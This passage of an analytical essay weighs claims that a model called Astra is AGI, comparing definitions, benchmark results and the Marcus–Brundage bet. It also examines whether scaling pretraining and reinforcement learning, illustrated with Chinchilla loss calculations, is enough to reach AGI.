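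Sam Altman did not join in. He had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

### The argument for arrival

The most careful version of the claim came from four academics at the University of California, San Diego. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* as a comment in the journal *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Together with Brockman's remarks, it suggests an argument with three premises:

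1. No human masters every field, so a general intelligence does not have to either.
2. What matters is what a system can do, and not what it is made of or how it works inside.
3. Current systems perform at the level of competent people, and often of experts, across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

The argument depends mainly on its first premise. A brilliant chemist may speak only one language and be unable to read a balance sheet, yet nobody doubts that she has general intelligence. No individual human would meet a standard that required perfection or the ability to do everything that any person can do. Chen and colleagues also argue that a general intelligence need not resemble a human one or be superhuman.

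For the third premise, they sort the evidence by how demanding it is. The lowest tier includes ordinary conversation and schoolwork, and the next includes expert achievements such as solving olympiad mathematics problems. They argue that language models have reached both. They consider a further tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, unnecessary because almost no humans reach it. They think it is inconsistent to infer intelligence from this sort of behaviour in people but not in machines.

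Astra added to this evidence, especially outside conversation. Axios describes an OpenAI demonstration in which it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. Brockman told Stratechery that some instructions OpenAI had carefully written for earlier models made Astra perform worse, because it found better approaches by itself. If true, this is a sign of generality, since a narrow system depends on someone working out the procedure beforehand. But it is the company's own account of how it uses its product.

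Some people think general AI arrived much earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google made this argument with the computer scientist Peter Norvig in 2023, and repeated it to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He treats generality and performance as separate dimensions, much as *Levels of AGI* does. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were poor at many things but general, because a user could ask them for almost anything. He thinks a system that masters language also gains a broad capacity, because predicting the next word draws on so much knowledge of the world.

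Two people can agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define "general" differently. If "general" only means that a system attempts a wide range of tasks, then Agüera y Arcas is right and AI reached the milestone several years ago. Most definitions in use also require the system to do those tasks about as well as people.

### Where the argument is open to attack

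No human masters every field, so an AGI need not already have every skill. But this doesn't show that an AI can qualify without being able to acquire the skills it lacks. A chemist who cannot read a balance sheet could learn to in a few months and keep the skill for years, and the learning-based definitions treat this ability to learn as central to general intelligence.

Brockman would probably rely on the second premise in his reply. His interviewer at Stratechery suggested that AGI might mean an AI that learns continually, whereas current agents manage by writing things down. Brockman called it a detail whether memory is stored in a model's weights (its parameters) or in a scratchpad of notes. He thinks the real question is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt, and he was surprised by how well notes had worked. In effect, he accepts notes as a form of memory, as some testers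 would under the psychometric definition. It is then an empirical question whether an agent with notes can become good at an unfamiliar job the way a new employee does.

The philosopher Edward Feser attacks the second premise. Briggs's *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes his objection that the academics offer no serious definition of intelligence and end up relying on the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Feser argues that this test cannot distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. That distinction may matter a lot to whether machines understand anything, but it matters much less to whether they are AGI on the definitions in use, which concern performance or learning. For example, an employer gets the benefit of an accountant if a simulated one produces correct accounts for years.

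Evidence can settle only the third premise, and a system can handle an impressive range of tasks without being reliable. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents use a computer. That score is hard to reconcile with Brockman's description in the spring of AGI as able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer, unless Astra lost points on tasks that most people would fail too. Axios also cautioned that it was not yet clear how well Astra could handle advanced real-world work without critical errors.

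Two veteran AGI researchers gave Musser other reasons for doubt. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human mind and learn much better from much less reading. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach's objection is strong if AGI means efficient learning, as it does for Chollet. Goertzel's is weaker than it sounds, because an AI that could do everything one accomplished researcher does, and do it faster, would be at human level in his line of work.

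### What independent testers said

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called the model a step change but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did well on efficiency. With OpenAI's own setup, it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of the levels.

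ARC Prize has held back from declaring AGI because its test covers a small part of "any skill". The test's environments have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas real situations are messier and people often have to decide for themselves what is worth doing. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, which protects it from the charge that it changed its standard after Astra's score. It had nonetheless let expectations get fairly high. When the best models scored below 1 percent, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

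Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, similarly told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system adapts to new problems and leaves out many other aspects of intelligence. He was very confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra cannot.

Walsh is very likely right, but a defender of Astra can answer that most adults would also fail something that an eight-year-old finds trivial, such as reading Chinese, which an eight-year-old in Shanghai can do. A better version of Walsh's test would ask for something that practically every eight-year-old can do, wherever they grew up, and that the AI still cannot do after some practice. Such failures would be evidence that the system lacks an ability rather than just specific training.

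### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, the critic of scaling who helped write the psychometric definition of AGI, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). As a standard, he pointed to a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027. The right-hand column shows roughly who could do each one.

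| Task, in brief | Comparable human |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists, and summarize it accurately | Ordinary viewer |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary reader |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary player |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Journalist |
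| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Lawyer |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Very good programmer |
| Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Specialist mathematician |
| Write Pulitzer-level books with little or no human involvement | Leading author |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human involvement | Leading screenwriter |
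| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Leading scientist |

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, sets out a bet that a panel of judges will decide. If AI succeeds at eight or more tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. To break even on average, Brundage needs at least a 20,000/22,000 chance of winning, or about 91 percent. Predictions from 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17 percent.

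The eight-of-ten threshold makes this a very demanding test. The last three tasks require work as good as that of the world's leading authors, screenwriters and scientists, so a system cannot pass without doing at least one thing that very few people ever do. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The bet's terms support this reading, because Marcus took the criteria from two earlier essays, which covered both AGI and intelligence on a par with leading humans.

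Passing would be strong evidence for AGI, but failing is weak evidence against it, because an AI could match the median skilled adult at nearly everything and never write a prize-winning novel. The more ordinary tasks are better for judging Astra. When Astra came out, Marcus said that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knew, according to a copy of his remarks in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. If that were still true of following a film or writing an accurate obituary, it would count heavily against claims of human-level generality. But because the tasks are worded with terms such as "reliably" and "arbitrary", someone has to test a system many times to establish whether it succeeds.

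A mathematical result from November 2026 bears on two of the harder tasks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. They also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean specialists verified it. The first Lean version ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

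This discovery is surely equal to many that have won prizes, but it does not clearly satisfy the condition of little or no human involvement. Alpöge says he started from two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) likewise found that humans still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The Lean version shows that an AI can help formalize an extremely long argument, but the bet requires doing this for *any* published proof, including those that other people wrote tersely and with steps missing.

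Elon Musk went much further and declared that superintelligence had arrived. In reply, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, asked why there were still no fully self-driving cars when most 17-year-olds can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. Other users objected that the teenager has had 17 years of training and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. The first is a fair point about how to count experience, but neither objection explains why a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis should be so far behind a child at handling objects. LeCun's examples count against AGI only if its definition includes physical skills, but they are a serious problem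 for Musk's claim because superintelligence is supposed to exceed people at nearly everything.

### How Astra compares with older tests

Researchers had proposed tests for general intelligence long before any company had an interest in passing them. The AGI Society, a research association, assessed Astra against these tests a week after the launch. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and found that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

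The society's comparison mainly records which experiments are missing. For Turing's imitation game, the original form of the Turing test, the society cites only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models. It gives the same entry for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to originate something that its designers cannot explain by its design. Astra's clearest independent result is on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI supplied many of the other scores, including 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The society found no direct evaluation of Astra for several other proposed aspects of general intelligence.

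Some of the older tests would be difficult even to attempt. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. The robot student test requires it to enrol at a university, take the same classes as people and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do. A model on a server cannot make coffee without a robot, but whether that counts against it depends on whether AGI includes physical work. The charter's definition seems to include it, while Hendrycks and colleagues' does not. The employment test is probably the most relevant of the three to AI-run companies, but it requires evidence from actual jobs rather than benchmark scores.

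The AGI Society also noted that claims that AGI has arrived can exaggerate by crediting one system with capabilities spread across several. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model had produced the solution, and Astra had helped to formalize and check it. Similarly, Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis in November is not evidence that Astra is general. If one AI can prove theorems, another can drive a taxi and a third can write good briefs, then AI as a field covers a lot of human work, but no single system has been shown to be AGI. An organization could still use all three, much as it employs people with different skills.

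### Whether there is a line to cross

Some researchers reject the question of whether AGI has arrived. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI will not have sudden, large effects on the world upon reaching any particular level of capability. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt about what had happened. The economic effects of AI depend on companies finding uses for it, reorganizing their work and dealing with the law, which takes years or decades. Nobody can infer those effects from a model's properties, so declaring a model to be AGI gives businesses and governments little to act on.

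The reaction to Astra fits this account quite well. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) was headlined as an explanation of why the market didn't care. A narrower threshold did have immediate consequences. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios reports that the company slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest capabilities to a small group of testers. Unlike "AGI", the cybersecurity label named a specific ability and came with precautions that OpenAI had set in advance.

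This also suggests a limit to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Slow adoption is a good reason not to expect an economic jump on the day a model comes out, but a weaker reason to think no capability can have sudden effects, because an AI that breaks into computer systems does not need companies to reorganize first.

The objection to *Levels of AGI*, that a system's grade depends on which tasks count, also has a more general, formal version. Let s(a, t) be the score of agent a on task t, and let D(t) be the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to one. The agent's overall score is then

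G(a, D) = Σ D(t) · s(a, t), summed over all tasks t.

Suppose there are only two kinds of task, computer work and manual work. An AI scores 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second, while a typical person scores 0.7 and 0.8. If computer work has weight w, the AI's overall score is 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), or 0.2 + 0.7w, and the person's is 0.7w + 0.8(1 − w), or 0.8 − 0.1w. The AI equals or beats the person when w is at least 0.75. Whether it has reached "human level" therefore depends on whether computer work makes up at least three-quarters of the tasks, which can't be determined by studying the AI.

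Treating all tasks equally does not avoid the choice of which tasks matter. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. One algorithm can therefore be better than another only on a narrower or unequally weighted set of problems, such as those people face.

Whether a real model qualifies also depends on the choice of test. TechSpot (2026) noted that Astra had near-perfect scores on several benchmarks but trailed Claude in other areas. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that a phrase like "generally smarter than humans" does not specify the tasks, environments or tools. She concluded that public evidence could not show Astra to be AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it against.

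The formal argument doesn't apply to an AI that does at least as well as people on *every* task, because it matches or beats them overall whatever the weights are. In the example, raising the AI's score on manual tasks from 0.2 to 0.8 would make the choice of w irrelevant. The dispute over weights is therefore worst for systems with very uneven abilities, which is what Brockman meant by "jagged". As a system's weakest abilities improve, more of the reasonable weightings give the same answer.

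AGI can be a real goal even though it has no sharp boundary. Someone driving south from Hamburg to the Alps cannot say at which metre the mountains begin, but they know that Hamburg is not in the Alps and that Zermatt is, and they can tell whether they are getting closer. GPT-4 was clearly not AGI on any definition that requires human-level performance across the board, and a system that could learn and do any human job would clearly be AGI on nearly all definitions. Astra is somewhere in between. It has a plausible claim to be AGI on definitions that require broad competence at a computer, but a weak one on those that require physical skill or consistently autonomous work. Asking whether AGI has arrived is therefore not very useful for a model like Astra, but it is still useful to ask whether more of the same methods will produce a system that clearly qualifies.

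## The case that scaling current methods is enough

People who expect current methods to produce AGI usually reason in four steps:

1. A model's prediction error falls predictably as developers put more computation into pretraining.
2. Lower error has brought broader ability.
3. When one form of scaling slowed down, developers found another.
4. The gaps that remain look like engineering problems.

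Researchers have measured the fall in error carefully. The claim that only engineering remains is mostly the judgement of people who build the systems.

### How error falls with computation

The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results. It is known as the Chinchilla formula, after the largest model they trained:

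L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **L** is the predicted loss of a model with **N** parameters after training on **D** tokens.
- **E** is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because language is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure whether a sentence will end "on Monday" or "on Tuesday".
- **A/N^α** is the additional loss that comes from the model's limited size.
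- **B/D^β** is the additional loss that comes from the limited amount of text.
- **α** and **β** determine how quickly these two terms shrink.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. The formula is mainly useful for finding the best balance.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original plots and found that the published constants did not fit them. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants enough to bias the predictions. The corrected formula is

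L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The size term is 0.0815 and the text term is 0.0752, for a loss of 1.974. With ten times the computation, a developer could make both the model and the text about 3.16 times larger (the square root of ten). The two terms would shrink to 0.0546 and 0.0493, and the loss would fall by 0.053, or 2.7 percent, to 1.921. The calculation continues in the table.

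| Computation | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | 7.20 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 6.83 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | 6.59 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 | 6.44 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 1.817 | 6.15 |

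Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the loss that is still above the floor, and halving that remaining loss takes about 49 times more computation. The returns are predictable but diminish steeply. The amount of training text matters as much as the size of the model. If the developer made the model ten times larger and reused the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss would fall only to 1.929, and no model trained on that much text, however large, could get below 1.892.

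The constants are published to four decimal places but are less certain than that. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual way of fitting them, in which a computer starts from a grid of guesses (4,500 combinations in the original version) and keeps the result that fits best. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published, the same tenfold increase would lower the loss by 0.072. With those in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which come from the smaller training runs in the same data, the drop would be 0.042. The formula also becomes less accurate the further people extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fitted the formula to small runs and used it to predict larger ones, with up to 50 times the computation of the largest run they had fitted. The errors grew with that gap, so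 a lab can trust the curve much more for its next model than for one three generations later.

### From lower error to new abilities

A lower loss matters because predicting text well often requires understanding what the text is about. For example, the easiest way to predict the last line of a worked sum is to do the sum. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts this idea at the centre of his account of AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a very large predictor.

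He supports this with OpenAI's record. The company measures loss on a fixed set of code that it keeps out of training, so the numbers are not comparable with those for Chinchilla. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that it calls transformative, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions after an upgrade. A model with a loss of 0.99 gives the correct next token an average (geometric mean) probability of 37 percent, compared with 40 percent at 0.91 and 47 percent at 0.76.

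Ten percentage points seem like a small difference between a chatbot and a research mathematician, partly because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult inference, and a model's probability for those tokens rises from 1 percent to 90 percent. The model has gained an important ability, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045, less than a tenth of the reduction from ten times more computation in the Chinchilla example. A slight improvement in predicting blank lines in code could lower the loss by the same amount.

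Another reason is that small errors compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will do so 90 percent of the time. A gradual improvement in prediction can therefore look like the sudden appearance of a new skill.

For the same reasons, nobody can predict from the loss which abilities will appear. Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is a weakness in the case for scaling, because the record gives good reason to expect more unexpected abilities, but no particular reason to expect that one of them will be the ability to learn a job and remember it.

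### Further forms of scaling

OpenAI's models improved a great deal in the almost three years after GPT-4, even though its pretraining barely improved by this measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored about the same as GPT-4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and some headlines declared that scaling was dead.

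Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, showed where the improvement came from when he answered Pachocki in December 2026. Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. He compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

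| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Better pretraining produced GPT-4.5, which scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

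Developers scale reinforcement learning by adding tasks and attempts. They scale computation at the time of use by letting the model work longer or by choosing among several answers. Reinforcement learning on hard problems also helps the model make better use of extra time. A developer pays for pretraining once, however many people use the model, but pays for long working every time somebody asks a question. An answer that takes 50,000 tokens of working costs roughly 50 times as much as one that takes 1,000.

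The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that both forms scale poorly. He compared the charts OpenAI published alongside o1 and estimated that multiplying the computation for reinforcement learning improved results about half as much as multiplying the computation per answer by the same factor. On that estimate, matching the effect of 100 times more computation per answer takes 100², or 10,000, times more computation for reinforcement learning. He also pointed out that a model learns little from each attempt. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, whereas an attempt graded only right or wrong yields at most one bit of information, even if it is thousands of tokens long. If the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

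Spending on reinforcement learning could still grow very fast at first because it started small. If reinforcement learning costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, a developer can spend ten times as much on it and raise the total bill by only 9 percent. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Part of the rapid progress after o1 may therefore have been a one-time gain.

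Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, is more optimistic about these limits. Its researchers think that OpenAI scaled up later training on a smaller model for GPT-5 because it was short of time. Reinforcement learning at that scale needs a lot of experimentation and high-quality tasks, and both take months. On this view, the method was held back partly by preparation time rather than by a poor return on computation. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-4.5. This does not refute Ord's estimate of the returns, but it makes a pause in pretraining weaker evidence of a lasting limit.

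Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* makes a stronger claim, about the cost of running models ("inference"). One test is whether the cost of running an agent doubles faster than the length of the tasks it can complete. If it does, progress depends on increasingly expensive answers. If cost grows more slowly than task length, developers are getting more work for each dollar.

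### The capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising, whereas it should have flattened if the returns on computation were collapsing. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6 in March 2025, GPT-5 150 in August, and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in March 2026. The increase is about 15 points a year, with an uncertainty of two or three points on most scores. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5 mini*, which compares that model with the best results to date, lists a top score of 173.

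The index rose about twice as fast after mid-to-late 2024 as before. Over the same few months, according to Epoch AI, developers used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and they used more computation per answer. The index can't show how much each change contributed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's had a similar one only in late 2025. This suggests to nostalgebraist that each company got a single boost of about a factor of two when it took up large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, a new form of scaling may raise the speed of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

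The index also has no point that corresponds to AGI, and its units depend on statistical choices, as those of an IQ test do. It averages over benchmarks, and developers train models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Epoch examined four measures of progress and found no acceleration in the one it built from results on WeirdML, a test that lets a model submit code only five times and use no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of work. If so, the fastest gains may be confined to the kinds of work developers train for, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting scaling to produce *general* intelligence.

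### The return of pretraining

Pachocki's data cover the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and only became boring compared with reinforcement learning.

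The exact shape of the loss curve is uncertain. Ord worries that it is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. He also passes on a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new one puts more text into each token, every token is harder to predict, and the loss per token goes up even if the model is just as good. Without a correction, this would hide some progress between 2023 and 2025 and make the later fall look more abrupt. Since the test set is code, a developer can also lower the loss by putting more code into the training data. Still, Anthropic has found something similar. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability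 score than the company's best released model, Fable 5.2.

It is harder to tell whether more computation caused the fall. OpenAI published its losses by date, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training computation instead. For a rough calculation, suppose that the loss on OpenAI's code follows the same law as Chinchilla's, so that each tenfold increase in computation removes a third of the loss above the floor. Going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 would then take about 5 times more computation if the floor is 0.3, about 12 times if it is 0.5, and about 37 times if it is 0.6. Nobody knows the floor, a problem that Pachocki acknowledges, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. He expects progress on the measure to slow near the floor while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. He may be right, but real stagnation would then be hard to recognize.

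The companies' disclosures about their methods suggest that research mattered at least as much as size. OpenAI credits long-term research and investment in computation, and gives automation only a small part. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵, so these much stronger models each used less than five times as much. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes an ordinary explanation for OpenAI's sudden drop: the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing capacity available. This fits Brockman's description of Spud, the internal name of a newly pretrained model, as perhaps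 two years' worth of research coming to fruition.

If gw is right, OpenAI's loss may not keep falling at the 2026 rate, because a company can use up a backlog of improvements only once. But the explanation supports the view that scaling is enough, since two years of modest improvements to a known recipe would be engineering and require no new principle.

### Whether the remaining gaps are engineering

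Brockman stated the conclusion most plainly. In an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI". By text models he meant the GPT series, which also handles speech and images. As evidence he mentioned a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time and got a solution from the model in 12 hours. He was also explaining why OpenAI, which lacked the computing power to do everything, had given up video generation, which it built differently, so the remark also justified a business decision. In the same answer he said OpenAI still had to "do the further science and research", which involves more than adding computers.

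Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in a remark quoted in *AGI, ASI, A*I* that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", you come to think that we will reach AGI by 2026 or 2027. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence, and people who predicted that such trends would stop have often been wrong. But the trend will continue only if its causes do, and the rate of improvement alone doesn't show how much of the progress came from computation and how much from new ideas.

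Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, came closest to naming the remaining gaps. After the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, he wrote that models no longer lacked intelligence, only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). He compared this to the situation in December 2024, when models could already solve the hardest problems in a competition for gifted school mathematicians, which demand more intellectual ability than most office work. They were not yet much use in offices because they lacked context and practical skills. Two years of work on those gaps produced capable agents. He argued that models will also be able to do AI research, since it is certainly easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

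The history partly supports Wang, because agents became far more useful without any change to their basic design. But his inference holds only if one scale of difficulty applies to both people and machines. A person who can prove deep theorems can also learn how a particular office works, whereas an AI might be able to do only the first. Wang also counts "domain-specific know-how" as engineering, although it covers a great deal. If developers can supply it by collecting examples from each profession, then he is right, and what remains is a lot of engineering work. If much of it exists only in particular workplaces and changes every month, an AI would have to learn it on the job, which critics of scaling say current methods can't do.

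### Whether each form of scaling was a breakthrough

Researchers have found a new form of scaling whenever an old one slowed, but this record can also count against the argument. Transformers, reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, and tool use were all once new ideas. *AGI, ASI, A*I* raises this objection by asking where AI would be now if everyone had said three years earlier that nothing more was needed. Someone who predicted in 2023 that larger versions of GPT-4 would be enough would have been wrong, even though progress continued.

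Defenders of scaling can reply that current methods now include those ideas, so the question is whether anything else is missing. They can also argue that scaling made the ideas possible. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 was the model that could use written-out reasoning productively, and this led to the reasoning models. Reinforcement learning was decades old by then, but rewarding correct answers achieves little if a model never produces any. On this view, the hard part was building a good enough predictor, and the next step was fairly obvious after that.

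This reply works well against the charge that the past successes were luck, but less well for the trend lines. The capabilities index rose at a steady rate from 2024 to 2026 while thousands of researchers kept changing the methods, so continuing the line assumes that they will keep finding improvements of similar value. Pachocki seems to expect this. He thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, partly because AI will help to find them. Rapid progress of that kind wouldn't show that the methods of late 2026 are enough. There is much stronger evidence that well-funded laboratories will keep improving their models than that they could do so with more chips and no new ideas.

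### If a new paradigm is needed after all

Scott Alexander makes a weaker claim that does not require scaling to be enough. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that AGI need not be far away even if language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is necessary.

He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time can be expected to last about as long again. Transformers were nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for an equally revolutionary advance is nine more years. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was 16 years old, so an advance of that size has a median wait of 16. The usual mathematical version of the rule gives the chance that the wait is at most x years when the current age is a:

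P = x/(a + x).

Alexander gives a 25 percent chance that the missing idea arrives within three to five years, depending on how big it is. If it is as big as transformers, which are nine years old, the chance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25 percent. If it is as big as deep learning, which is 16 years old, the chance reaches 25 percent after 16/3, or about 5.3, years.

The arithmetic is right, but it rests on very little evidence. One could instead assume that breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady average rate. Alexander lists neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010 and transformers in 2017. Three advances after the first, in about 71 years, imply a 12 percent chance of another within three years and 19 percent within five. Counting from deep learning in 2010 and adding chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning models (2024)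 gives three later advances in 16 years, which raises the chances to 43 and 61 percent. So 25 percent is a reasonable middle value, but the estimate depends mainly on what counts as a paradigm.

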